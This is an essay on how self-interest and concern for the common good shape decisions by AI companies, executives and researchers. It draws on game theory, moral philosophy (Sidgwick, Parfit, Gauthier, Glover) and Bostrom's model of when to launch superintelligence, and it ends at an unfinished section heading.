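# Self-interest and the common good in decisions about advanced AI

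## What self-interest and the common good mean in decisions about AI

People and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence stand to gain a great deal from it, but some of the risks they take fall on people who have no say in the decision. A company that sells a more capable model keeps the revenue. If a criminal then uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Such conflicts are much older than AI. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have studied them in overgrazed pastures, polluted cities and unpaid subway fares, and most of the vocabulary for discussing AI companies comes from that work. The main question is whether concern for humanity can change what people do when they stand to lose something by changing, and what makes that more likely.

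### One delay, four positions

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model more capable than any on the market, and its safety staff ask for six more months of testing.

The delay means a researcher on the project has to wait to see her work in use, and a rival laboratory may announce the same result first. If the company pays her partly in shares, the delay also puts her savings at risk.

AI companies are reluctant to limit their models because they fear losing ground to competitors, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The article gives the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died. Executives can also have non-commercial reasons for haste. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, writes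 that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. An executive who believes that will consider the lives that a delay could lose as well as the revenue.

An investor who puts the common good first gives up part of a return. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and estimates of the company's value as high as $2 trillion. In the same filing, the company told prospective buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A buyer who wants the company to go slower can't do much by voting,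 because public shareholders will have no say in how the founders run it.

A member of the public who owns no shares would wait longer for the model's benefits, such as a better diagnosis or cheaper legal advice, but the model would be less likely to harm her. Nobody asks her whether she accepts this trade-off. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

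### Whose good counts

Narrow self-interest is what is good for a person or firm, leaving out any concern for others. The word "narrow" is there because of an old objection that every act is selfish in the end, since even someone who acts from conscience must want to. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, addressed this by separating payoffs from utilities. A payoff is what a person receives in money or security. A utility is whatever moves the choice, and it can include altruism, social norms and conscience. He observed that few of us would take $500 with nothing for a friend over $498 for each. Giving up the two dollars could be called "ultimately selfish", but the friend still receives $498. A person acts against narrow self-interest when they choose a lower payoff for themselves, whatever their motives.

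The common good is what is good for everyone affected by a decision, including people with no say in it. Philosophers often use the phrase more narrowly. *The Common Good*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses it for the facilities and interests, such as courts and clean air, that members of a community have a duty to care for because of their relationship to one another. The wider sense is more useful here because AI can endanger people who share no political community with the company that built it. The wider sense also leaves open what the common good requires. Restraint means building, releasing or using AI more slowly, more safely or less than one could. It is not the same as serving the common good, because it can also harm outsiders, as Amodei's story about his father shows.

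A person can care about other people without caring about humanity as a whole. *The Common Good* describes a "private society" whose members may love their families and friends but take no interest in anyone further off. Such a person might work hard to improve the local school, but would follow a national election only for its effects on her own neighbourhood. The researcher with shares may want the money for her children. That isn't selfish in the ordinary sense, but the effect on a stranger is the same whether greed or parental love sped up the release. With a worldwide risk, the two kinds of concern overlap, since nobody can protect her own children from a global catastrophe without protecting everyone else's. But her restraint lowers the risk to her children only very slightly, while they would benefit from the full value of the shares.

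An externality is a cost or benefit of an act that falls on people other than the one who acts. In Dawes's example, ten herdsmen each graze one 1,000-pound bull on a common pasture. When one man adds a second bull, there is less grass for each animal, and every bull now weighs 900 pounds. He has 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, but the other nine men have each lost 100 pounds of cattle, and the whole herd weighs 100 pounds less than before. Externalities can also be good. Adam Smith's butcher and baker feed the town while pursuing their own profits. Dawes argues that Smith and Garrett Hardin, who made the ruined pasture famous, were describing different situations and did not disagree about self-interest. AI companies produce both good and bad externalities, and nobody can measure them the way a herdsman can weigh cattle.

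A public good, such as street lighting or national defence, is something people can enjoy without paying for it and without leaving less for others. The philosopher Tim Juvshik calls AI itself a public good in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, but this seems wrong in one respect, because a company can refuse its model to anyone who doesn't pay. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) explains that private and group interests are typically easy to align when sellers can exclude people and one person's use does not exhaust the supply. Selling AI roughly meets these conditions, but making AI safe does not, because no company can limit the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe to its paying customers.

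Free riding is benefiting from others' restraint or contributions without offering any oneself. In 2023 thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Juvshik worried that if a company complied, its rivals could get ahead while still sharing in the benefits of safer development.

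### Two firms

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. Two AI firms can face this dilemma when each can either hold back or race, meaning develop AI as fast as possible. In each pair of invented numbers below, the first is for Firm A and the second is for Firm B. Higher numbers are better for the firm.

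| | Firm B restrains | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Firm A does not know what Firm B will do, but it earns one point more by racing in either case. If B restrains, A earns 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A earns 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. B can reason the same way about A, so both race and earn 1 each, when both could have earned 3 by restraining. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A friendly meeting between the two chief executives beforehand would not help if they care only about these payoffs, because an unenforced promise does not change them.

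Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they have built more detailed models of AI races. Even this small version shows that the problem can arise between just two parties. In a passage quoted in *The Free Rider Problem*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand never could. His two neighbours succeed because the project fails if either drops out, so a shirker gains nothing, whereas in the table the shirker collects 4.

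The table leaves out the public. Dawes defined social dilemmas by comparing each party's payoffs only with that same party's other payoffs, so no one has to weigh a company's profit against a stranger's danger. But this means the definition can miss the worst case. Suppose that two racing firms earned 3.5 each because the damage fell entirely on outsiders. The firms would then have no dilemma and would not want a truce, and the public would be no safer. *The Free Rider Problem* makes the same observation about climate change. A generation that passes its burdens on to the next is not itself worse off, so the problem is "worse than" one of collective action. Whether the people who build AI have reasons of their own to hold back therefore depends a good deal on how much of the danger would fall on them.

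### Three routes to the same pause

Racing wins in the table by a single point. Three different things could overturn it.

Concern for others may outweigh self-interest. Suppose each racing firm does 20 points of harm to outsiders, and an executive gives outsiders' losses a tenth of the weight she gives her own firm's profits. Racing gains her firm 1 point, but she counts the harm to outsiders as 2, so she holds back. Any weight above one twentieth would lead to the same choice, though her firm would still earn less than it could. This reasoning holds only if her restraint spares outsiders the 20 points of harm. If she expects a rival to do the same damage anyway, she may decide to race even though she cares just as much. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic raises a version of this difficulty in its prospectus, warning that the rest of the industry may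 not adopt similar safety measures and that its own approach may not remove the remaining risks.

Self-interest may favour restraint if the payoffs differ from those first assumed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Suppose that a lone racer loses so many staff and customers that it ends with 2 points instead of 4. A firm then does better by showing restraint if its rival does too (3 points rather than 2), but still does better by racing if its rival races (1 point rather than 0). The game now has two equilibria, one in which both firms show restraint and one in which both race, and which one they reach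 depends on what each expects the other to do.

Rules may change what self-interest favours. A fine of 2 points for racing cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and each firm's payoff from a mutual race from 1 to −1, so restraint earns more whatever the rival does. Any fine above 1 is enough, provided the firms expect to pay it. Thomas Hobbes proposed this kind of enforcement for civil disorder, and Juvshik proposes it for AI. Dawes points out that society has to pay for the policing, which leaves everyone with less than voluntary cooperation would have given them. If inspections cost each firm half a point, both finish on 2.5. If they cost more than 2 points each, the firms would have been better off racing, though the public might still think the money well spent.

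All three look alike from outside, because in each case a company announces that it will hold a model back for six months. The arguments over Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development show how little an announcement reveals about motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found readings that ranged from a marketing ploy to a proposal nowhere near strong enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that, apart from a commitment to outside evaluators, the company will slow down only if others do. That condition doesn't reveal much about motive either, since a firm that cares only about profit would set it, and so might a firm that cares a great deal about the common good but thinks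 that stopping alone would save nobody.

The motive matters because each source of caution fails under different conditions. A firm that is cautious because its customers like caution will stop when they lose interest. Laws bind only where somebody enforces them, and an executive's conscience no longer affects the firm's decisions after she leaves. *The Common Good* offers a related reason for wanting public officials who actually care: however well people design their institutions, private incentives will sometimes be too weak to produce the right act.

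### Recognising costly restraint

Motives are hard to observe, so it is better to start with what actors do. Costly restraint is restraint that leaves an actor worse off in terms of its narrow self-interest. Four questions help to identify it and judge what it achieved.

1. What did the person or company give up, compared with what they would otherwise have had? A pledge about the future has cost little until the day it bites.
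2. What did they gain? Reputation, recruits and goodwill from regulators all count, and so does time, for a company that has fallen behind.
3. Would narrow self-interest explain the act? The comparison is with what someone who cared only about profit or career would have done in the same position.
4. Did the act change the outcome, or did somebody else simply do the thing instead?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the act is poor evidence of the actor's motive. The actor may still have been sincere, since people can do profitable things for good reasons.

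*The Common Good* gives an example from politics. During the Watergate scandal, President Nixon ordered his Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to fire the special prosecutor who was investigating him. Richardson resigned instead, giving up one of the highest offices in the country. He may have gained honour by resigning, but someone carefully protecting his career would hardly have sought it that way. The immediate answer to the fourth question is no, because another official, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor the same night. The longer-term answer is more favourable because of the public outcry that followed.

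Companies are harder to judge. Amodei writes that "at many points" Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. To test that claim, one would need to compare what Anthropic gave up each time with what it would otherwise have earned, and subtract what it gained in return. Amodei himself says responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, so a shrewd firm with no mission might have made some of the same choices. On the outcome, he argues that rivals copy good practices, most readily from a leader, but concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

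## Philosophical arguments on whether reason asks people to put the common good first

Psychological egoism is the claim that people pursue only their own good. A psychological egoist can accept that Elliot Richardson gave up high office, but will say he must have wanted something else for himself, such as honour or a quiet conscience. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, explains that on this view people can want others to be happy, but only as a means to their own happiness. Ethical egoism is the separate claim that people ought to pursue their own good, whether or not they always do.

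If psychological egoism is true, concern for humanity alone can never hold an AI company back, and anyone who wants restraint will have to make it in the company's interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* makes the same point about political institutions, which would have to give people selfish reasons to act well. Few major philosophers have explicitly held the view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, most philosophers reject it, largely because of arguments that Joseph Butler published in 1726, though it can still look like a background assumption in psychology and economics.

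### Whether everyone is selfish underneath

Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, separates self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires for things like food, revenge or a friend's welfare. Happiness comes from satisfying the particular desires, so someone who had only self-love would have nothing to enjoy. Eating food gives more pleasure than swallowing a stone only because people have an appetite for food. Butler agrees that every desire a person acts on is their own. But he argues that if acting on any desire of one's own counts as self-love, we will need new words to distinguish coolly calculating one's advantage from ruining oneself for a friend.

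Butler concludes that benevolence is no more opposed to self-love than ambition is. This is a modest claim, which doesn't guarantee that either motive will benefit the person who acts on it. A researcher can wreck her health pursuing a prize or her career helping strangers.

Feinberg argues that the usual case for egoism contains a mistake. It is trivially true that every voluntary act comes from the agent's own motives, but that doesn't show the motives are selfish. The fact that good deeds feel good doesn't show this either. Feinberg borrows a comparison from William James, who observed that an ocean liner burns coal throughout an Atlantic crossing, though burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage. Feinberg also retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who stopped a coach to pull some piglets out of the mud and then told his companion that he had done it purely for his own peace of mind.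 Feinberg replies that the piglets could not have disturbed Lincoln's peace of mind unless he already cared about them.

This reply seems a little too quick, because Lincoln might have found the sow's squealing unpleasant to think about, like a car alarm, and wanted only to stop the feeling. A determined egoist can say something similar about almost anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others, and the egoist can always answer that the soldier was deceiving himself about his reasons. Feinberg concedes that this answer involves no error of logic, but it is a sweeping claim about human psychology and needs evidence.

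The psychologist Daniel Batson designed experiments to test the idea that people help only to relieve their own discomfort. In one, published with colleagues in 1981, students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while she worked at a task. Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place. Some observers could leave if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the experimenters gave each observer a questionnaire in which Elaine's values were either very similar to the observer's own or very different.

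If people help only to end their own discomfort, observers who can walk out should mostly do so, even if they feel for Elaine. These are the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Low empathy** | 18% | 64% |
| **High empathy** | 91% | 82% |

Students with little empathy behaved much as the egoist would expect, while those with high empathy helped whether or not they could leave. Each group had only eleven students, but the Stanford entry reports the same pattern in several further experiments. It also describes a study of 680 online participants by McAuliffe and colleagues (2018), which confirmed that empathy is associated with helping, though that alone does not show why.

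The high-empathy students may have expected to keep thinking about Elaine after they left. Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this by varying how easily people thought they could put a victim out of mind, and empathy was still associated with helping. But believers may have expected God to punish them for leaving, and some students may have been following a norm of helpfulness without any deep concern for Elaine herself, so the entry calls Batson's findings "not conclusive". The norm explanation does not support psychological egoism, however, because an executive who held back purely from a sense of duty would refute it just as well as one who felt sympathy.

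One of Batson's results matters more for AI. When the experimenters described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even students who felt considerable empathy helped in the pattern that egoism predicts. Their concern may have been real but outweighed by the prospect of pain. Elaine was also a single, visible person whose values resembled the observer's, whereas the people an AI release might harm are mostly strangers, and often nobody can tell in advance who they will be.

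### Sidgwick's two kinds of reason

Even if people can make sacrifices for strangers, doing so might be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines rational egoism as the view that an action is rational if and only if it maximizes one's self-interest. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reluctantly concluded that nobody could argue a rational egoist out of this position.

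If an executive says that her own happiness is simply good, part of the good of the universe, one can ask her why a stranger's equal happiness should count for less. But she can instead claim only that her happiness is the rational goal for her. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick saw no way to prove that claim wrong, because the distinction between one person and another is "real and fundamental". She is concerned with how her own life goes in a way that she isn't concerned with anyone else's.

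Yet Sidgwick was just as sure of the opposite principle. It seemed to him as certain as any axiom of arithmetic that he should treat others as he ought to be treated himself, and do what was best for everyone. Both principles could be right only if doing one's duty was always in one's own interest in the end, for instance because God rewarded it. He had no intuition that this was so. He badly wanted it to be, but we know from experience that a large proportion of human desires end in disappointment.

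Philosophers call this the dualism of practical reason. Sidgwick did not think it made morality pointless, since duty and self-interest usually agree, and sympathy and upbringing would still pull people towards acting well. But when duty and self-interest clearly conflict, practical reason is "divided against itself" and stops being a motive on either side, so the stronger set of non-rational impulses determines what the person does. Sidgwick also expected more of these conflicts for someone trying to maximize everyone's happiness than for someone following ordinary morality, because she has to make larger sacrifices and faces disapproval from the people around her whenever she breaks an accepted rule for the greater good. An engineer who breaks a confidence to warn the public would face this kind of disapproval.

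Kraut (1998), in *Egoism and altruism*, reports the common objection that no fact about oneself justifies leaving everyone else out of one's ultimate aims, since anybody could give the reason "because she is me". This objection has little force against Sidgwick's egoist, who never claimed to be special and is happy for everybody else to be an egoist too. Skorupski, in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, re-examines why Sidgwick found three methods of ethics but only two in practical reason. He concludes, according to O'Neill's summary in *Sidgwick on Practical Reason*, that there is no dualism, because practical reason has many principles if conceived broadly and only one if conceived narrowly.

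The broad conception of reason fits decisions about AI better, at least if people can compare reasons of different kinds. If they never can, letting a city burn to keep a bonus is as rational as giving up the bonus to save the city. Hardly anyone believes that. Sidgwick showed that nobody can prove the egoist wrong from premises she accepts, but many people who are wrong can't be refuted that way either, so his argument doesn't force us to accept that conclusion.

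### When self-interest defeats itself

In Part One of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asks whether the self-interest theory fails by its own standards. *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?* (2010) quotes him as stating that, on this theory, a person's strongest reasons always favour the act that is best for that person. In a definition quoted by Adams (1989), Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when, if everyone successfully follows it, each person achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had. The New York Review of Books cites his example of an overcrowded peasant society, where having more children can be better for each family but is worse for each if all do it. This example has the same structure as the two-firm table.

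Parfit denied that this refutes the self-interest theory, and he seems to have been right. The theory is about what each individual has reason to do. Firm A does better by racing, whatever Firm B does, so following the theory did not make it worse off. Firm A lost points because Firm B also followed the theory, and Firm A could not have changed that. An egoist can call this outcome regrettable, vote for a treaty to prevent it, and still race until the treaty comes into force.

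The same kind of case is a bigger problem for ordinary morality, which tells people to give priority to their own children. Suppose every researcher speeds up a dangerous release to provide for her family, and the combined risk leaves every family worse off than if all had waited. Each researcher can say that she did the best she could for her children. Parfit argued that this is a real failure, because a morality is supposed to be something a group can follow together, and here the whole group has followed it successfully and harmed the children it told them to protect. He concluded that ordinary morality needs revising for such cases, so that parents do what would be best for all the children if everyone did it. Defending racing by appeal to family duty is therefore more exposed to Parfit's argument than defending it on selfish grounds.

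### Restraint from self-interest alone

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that egoists misjudge what serves their own interests. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two types of people. A straightforward maximizer takes the best payoff available each time. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and pursues her own interest with everyone else. If everyone could tell which type other people were, constrained maximizers would cooperate with one another, and nobody would cooperate with straightforward maximizers.

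In practice people can read one another only partly, and Gauthier's argument allows for this. Applied to the two-firm table, it needs three quantities:

- *r* is the share of firms that are constrained maximizers.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained firms recognise each other and both hold back.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained firm mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind, holds back, and loses out.

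Let *r* be the share of firms that are constrained, *p* the chance that two constrained firms recognise each other when they meet, and *q* the chance that a straightforward firm fools a constrained one when they meet. Every firm starts with the 1 point it would get from a mutual race. A constrained firm gains 2 points when it finds a partner and loses 1 when a rival fools it, so it can expect 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward firm gains 3 when it fools another firm, so it can expect 1 + 3*rq*. A constrained firm can therefore expect more points than a straightforward one when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/(2*r*). If half of all firms are constrained, they must be more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled. If only one in ten is, they must be more than six times as likely. So Gauthier's argument works best in an industry where restraint is already common and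 hard to fake. Outside inspectors could make restraint harder to fake.

Parfit objected to this kind of argument. He imagined a robber threatening a man to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, a firm may profit from being disposed to keep its word, but it doesn't follow that keeping its word is rational once its rival has already held back and breaking it would earn it 4 points. Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it, and philosophers have never settled the question.

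The other problem with Gauthier's view matters more to the public, because his agreements hold only between parties who can each offer the others something. He accepted that this leaves out animals and people not yet born. Two AI firms could keep every agreement with each other, as constrained maximizers should, while passing the danger on to people who had nothing to bargain with.

### Asking what we should do

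Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold keep the payoffs as they are and change the question each player asks. Their puzzle can be illustrated with two companies that must each choose one of two formats for sharing reports of AI accidents. If both choose the better format, they get 2 points each. If both choose the worse one, they get 1 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Everyone can see that both should choose the better format. But a company that asks only what it should do given the other's choice can conclude only that it should choose the same format as the other, whether that is the better or the worse one. Caring about the other company's profits doesn't help, because each would still need to know what the other will do.

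Team reasoning means asking "what should we do?" and then doing one's part. This makes the better format the obvious choice. In the two-firm table, the firms compare all four outcomes, see that mutual restraint is best for them as a pair, and both hold back, even if neither expects a reward or a punishment.

All this assumes that both firms reason as a team. If Firm B still asks what is best for Firm B, A's restraint gets A nothing and B gets 4. Bacharach's theory allows for this, and the table shows roughly how it matters. Suppose that each firm reasons as a team with probability *w* and otherwise races. If the team wants the highest total, holding back yields 2 + 4*w* on average and racing yields 2, so a team reasoner should hold back even when it thinks the other firm is very unlikely to be reasoning as a team. That would make it easy to exploit. If the team instead judges an outcome by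 how well the worse-off firm does, holding back yields 3*w*² + (1 − *w*)² on average and racing yields 1, so holding back is better only when *w* is above one half. Sugden's version is closer to this cautious policy. He ties team reasoning to mutual benefit and expects people to do their part when they have some assurance that others will do theirs.

Team reasoning can't supply that assurance. A firm can say "we reason as a team" as easily as it can make any other promise, and a rival that thinks only of itself has made no mistake by the theory's standards. The theory also leaves open who "we" are. If the team consists of the two firms, they may cooperate very well as a cartel. They will take harm to outsiders into account only if they count the public among "us".

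### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

A firm that expects its rivals to race may say its own restraint would make no difference. Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), where a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would take it if he didn't. Glover distinguished this from the excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter. To answer that second excuse, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl. In the second, each takes a single bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a difference that any villager would notice. The villagers go just as hungry, and Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm.

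Parfit's version, which the New Statesman retells, has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer turns every victim's dial up by one imperceptible notch, and by the end the victims are in agony. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, connects the question to the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which allegedly did slight and imperceptible harm to large numbers of people as well as killing others. Engineers who each bring forward the release of a dangerous AI system by an hour are in much the same position as the bandits.

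But "someone else will" is a different excuse, because a replaceable person may have no effect at all. Parfit's moral mathematics supports it in one respect. In his example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. I could be one of the four, but if I go elsewhere, a fifth person will take my place and I can save ten other people on my own. If I credit myself with a quarter of the miners, staying looks better, at 25 lives against 10. But the miners will live either way, and by staying I would let ten people die. A person's share of what a group does is therefore a poor guide to the difference that person makes, and this applies to blame as well as credit.

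Parfit then supposes that two people shoot a man at the same moment, and that either bullet would have killed him. Neither killer made a difference, but it would be absurd to excuse both. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he answered that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) examines what this claim means. Parfit himself had changed his mind by 1988. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what we do together. The draft defends judging acts by their consequences, and begins by distinguishing an act's objective rightness from its subjective rightness. That distinction helps with the gunmen, since someone who fires without knowing about the other bullet takes a serious risk of killing a man.

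Shelly Kagan used a similar idea in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for a new crate, so on average each customer is responsible for one chicken. Kagan thought gradual harms work the same way, because if we ask one of the torturers' victims how much it hurts after each notch, the answer has to change at some point. Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that both steps of this argument are open to doubt. A buyer may have good reason to think her purchase is nowhere near the one that triggers a new order, and the boundaries between levels of pain may be so vague that no single notch makes it worse.

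Both arguments apply to a job at an AI company. If the company must postpone a launch by a month for every ten engineers it loses, and nobody knows how close it is to the next ten, then each engineer who leaves has a one-in-ten chance of causing a month's delay. This is Kagan's calculation, a sensible default for people who know little. But Nefsky is right about an engineer who knows that the company has just hired forty replacements.

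The strength of the excuse therefore depends on how likely a rival is to do the same harm in the executive's place. In the earlier example, a firm gained 1 point by racing and outsiders lost 20, so an executive who gave outsiders' losses a weight above one twentieth would hold back. If there is an 80% chance that a rival would do the same harm, her restraint spares outsiders only 4 points on average, and she would hold back only if that weight were above one quarter. At 95%, the threshold rises to one, which means caring about outsiders as much as about her own firm. Above 95%, even an impartial executive would race. The excuse can therefore be sound, but only if the probability is very high, and the person estimating it usually benefits from a high estimate.

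The argument that a rival would build the system anyway also assumes that the rival would do the same thing at the same time. If the rival would take another year, holding back gives people another year to work on safety. If the rival would be more careless, building the system first may even reduce the harm, provided that the careful firm replaces the rival. If both firms end up building, the careful one has only added to the risk and given its rival a reason to hurry.

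Some philosophers would reject the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway, even when a calculation of the outcomes supports it. Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who is offered weapons work that he thinks is wrong and knows that a keener man will take the job if he refuses. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. On that view, a company may have to decline a project even if someone else will certainly carry it out and refusing will protect no one.

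If any nine of ten companies would go ahead without the tenth, no company can prevent the harm by stopping alone, but all ten could prevent it by stopping together. Someone who sincerely uses the excuse that others would build it anyway should therefore welcome a rule that stops all ten at once, since nobody else would then build it. A company that says its rivals leave it no choice, but lobbies against any rule that would bind them, is helping to create the situation it uses as an excuse.

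## Cost-benefit calculations for people now alive

The calculations so far include only what outsiders lose when a company races. But a launch might still be good for the people it endangers if advanced AI could prevent most deaths from illness and old age.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out when launching superintelligence would be worth the risk for people now alive. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who has a small chance of dying each day without the operation and a much larger chance of dying during it. About 170,000 people die every day, so in his view a world without superintelligence is not a safe alternative.

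He takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who exist now, or will exist whatever we choose, count. The answer depends heavily on whether we take this view or the impersonal one, on which the good of people who may or may not come to exist also counts.

### When a risky launch lengthens lives

Suppose that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

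(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. More generally, the highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the years people can expect without AI divided by the years they can expect with it.

If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, each would count double and the limit would be 67%.

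Nobody knows whether superintelligence could cure ageing, but the calculation can favour a risky launch even if a cure is unlikely. If a safe launch had only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, life expectancy after a safe launch would still be 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would be 77%. A bigger weakness is that the argument compares launching today only with never launching, when people could also wait.

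### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile, people go on dying at the present rate of about one in forty a year. A short delay gives the survivors a better chance of living through the launch, but some people die before it happens. The best time to launch is when the gain no longer exceeds the loss. By the formula in his appendix, this happens when the risk has fallen to

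(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
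|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | none | none | none | 7 months |
| **20%** | none | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| **50%** | none | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| **80%** | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate. If it falls fast, a few years are enough, and if it barely falls, waiting achieves little.

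Suppose that launching today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that this risk falls by 5% a year. Launching today then gives people now alive an average life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 8.8 years, which is the best choice in this model, raises it to about 774 years, but the launch still has a 32% chance of killing everyone. Waiting 40 years would cut the risk to about 6%, but only 37% of the people alive today would still be alive at launch, and the average life expectancy for everyone alive today would be about 507 years.

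Several changes to the assumptions would change the launch date, including discounting, which means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the wait in this example grows from 8.8 years to 15.3. Discounting has an even larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. A 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 undiscounted years and a 40-year life about 18, so the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%. But if life after a successful launch were also twice as good, discounting would partly favour launching sooner, and the wait would shorten to 5.7 years.

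Risk aversion also favours waiting. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. With a typical value for risk aversion from health economics, applied directly to years of life, a person would want about a 60% chance of winning to accept that bet. But the same value lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%, because a 35-fold gain in lifespan is still very large.

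Safety work may also go faster once the finished system exists and researchers can test it directly. Bostrom supposes a burst of very fast progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, and finally very slow progress. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months to a few years between finishing the system and deploying it. Hurrying to reach that stage can also be worthwhile, so his slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where the system would normally be five years away, the best launch date is only 1.3 years away.

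A company that cares only about profit will follow the first half of this advice, but the second half would require it to stop just when its product is finished and most valuable. A company ahead of its rivals could use up its lead by pausing, but Bostrom notes that such leads currently last only a few months. Safety tests don't solve this problem. In his model, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones does better than setting a launch date in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

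He also warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse. Developers might move to secret or military programmes, or computing power might build up during the pause and lead to a dangerous jump when progress resumed. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

Ordinary medicine could change the calculation too. If doctors could give people 200 more years of life without superintelligence, the best wait in the earlier example would rise from 8.8 years to about 37. Bostrom says that a foreseeable breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting 50 years. But he does not estimate how likely one is, which is a serious gap because his argument relies heavily on people dying while they wait.

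### Whose interests favour an early launch

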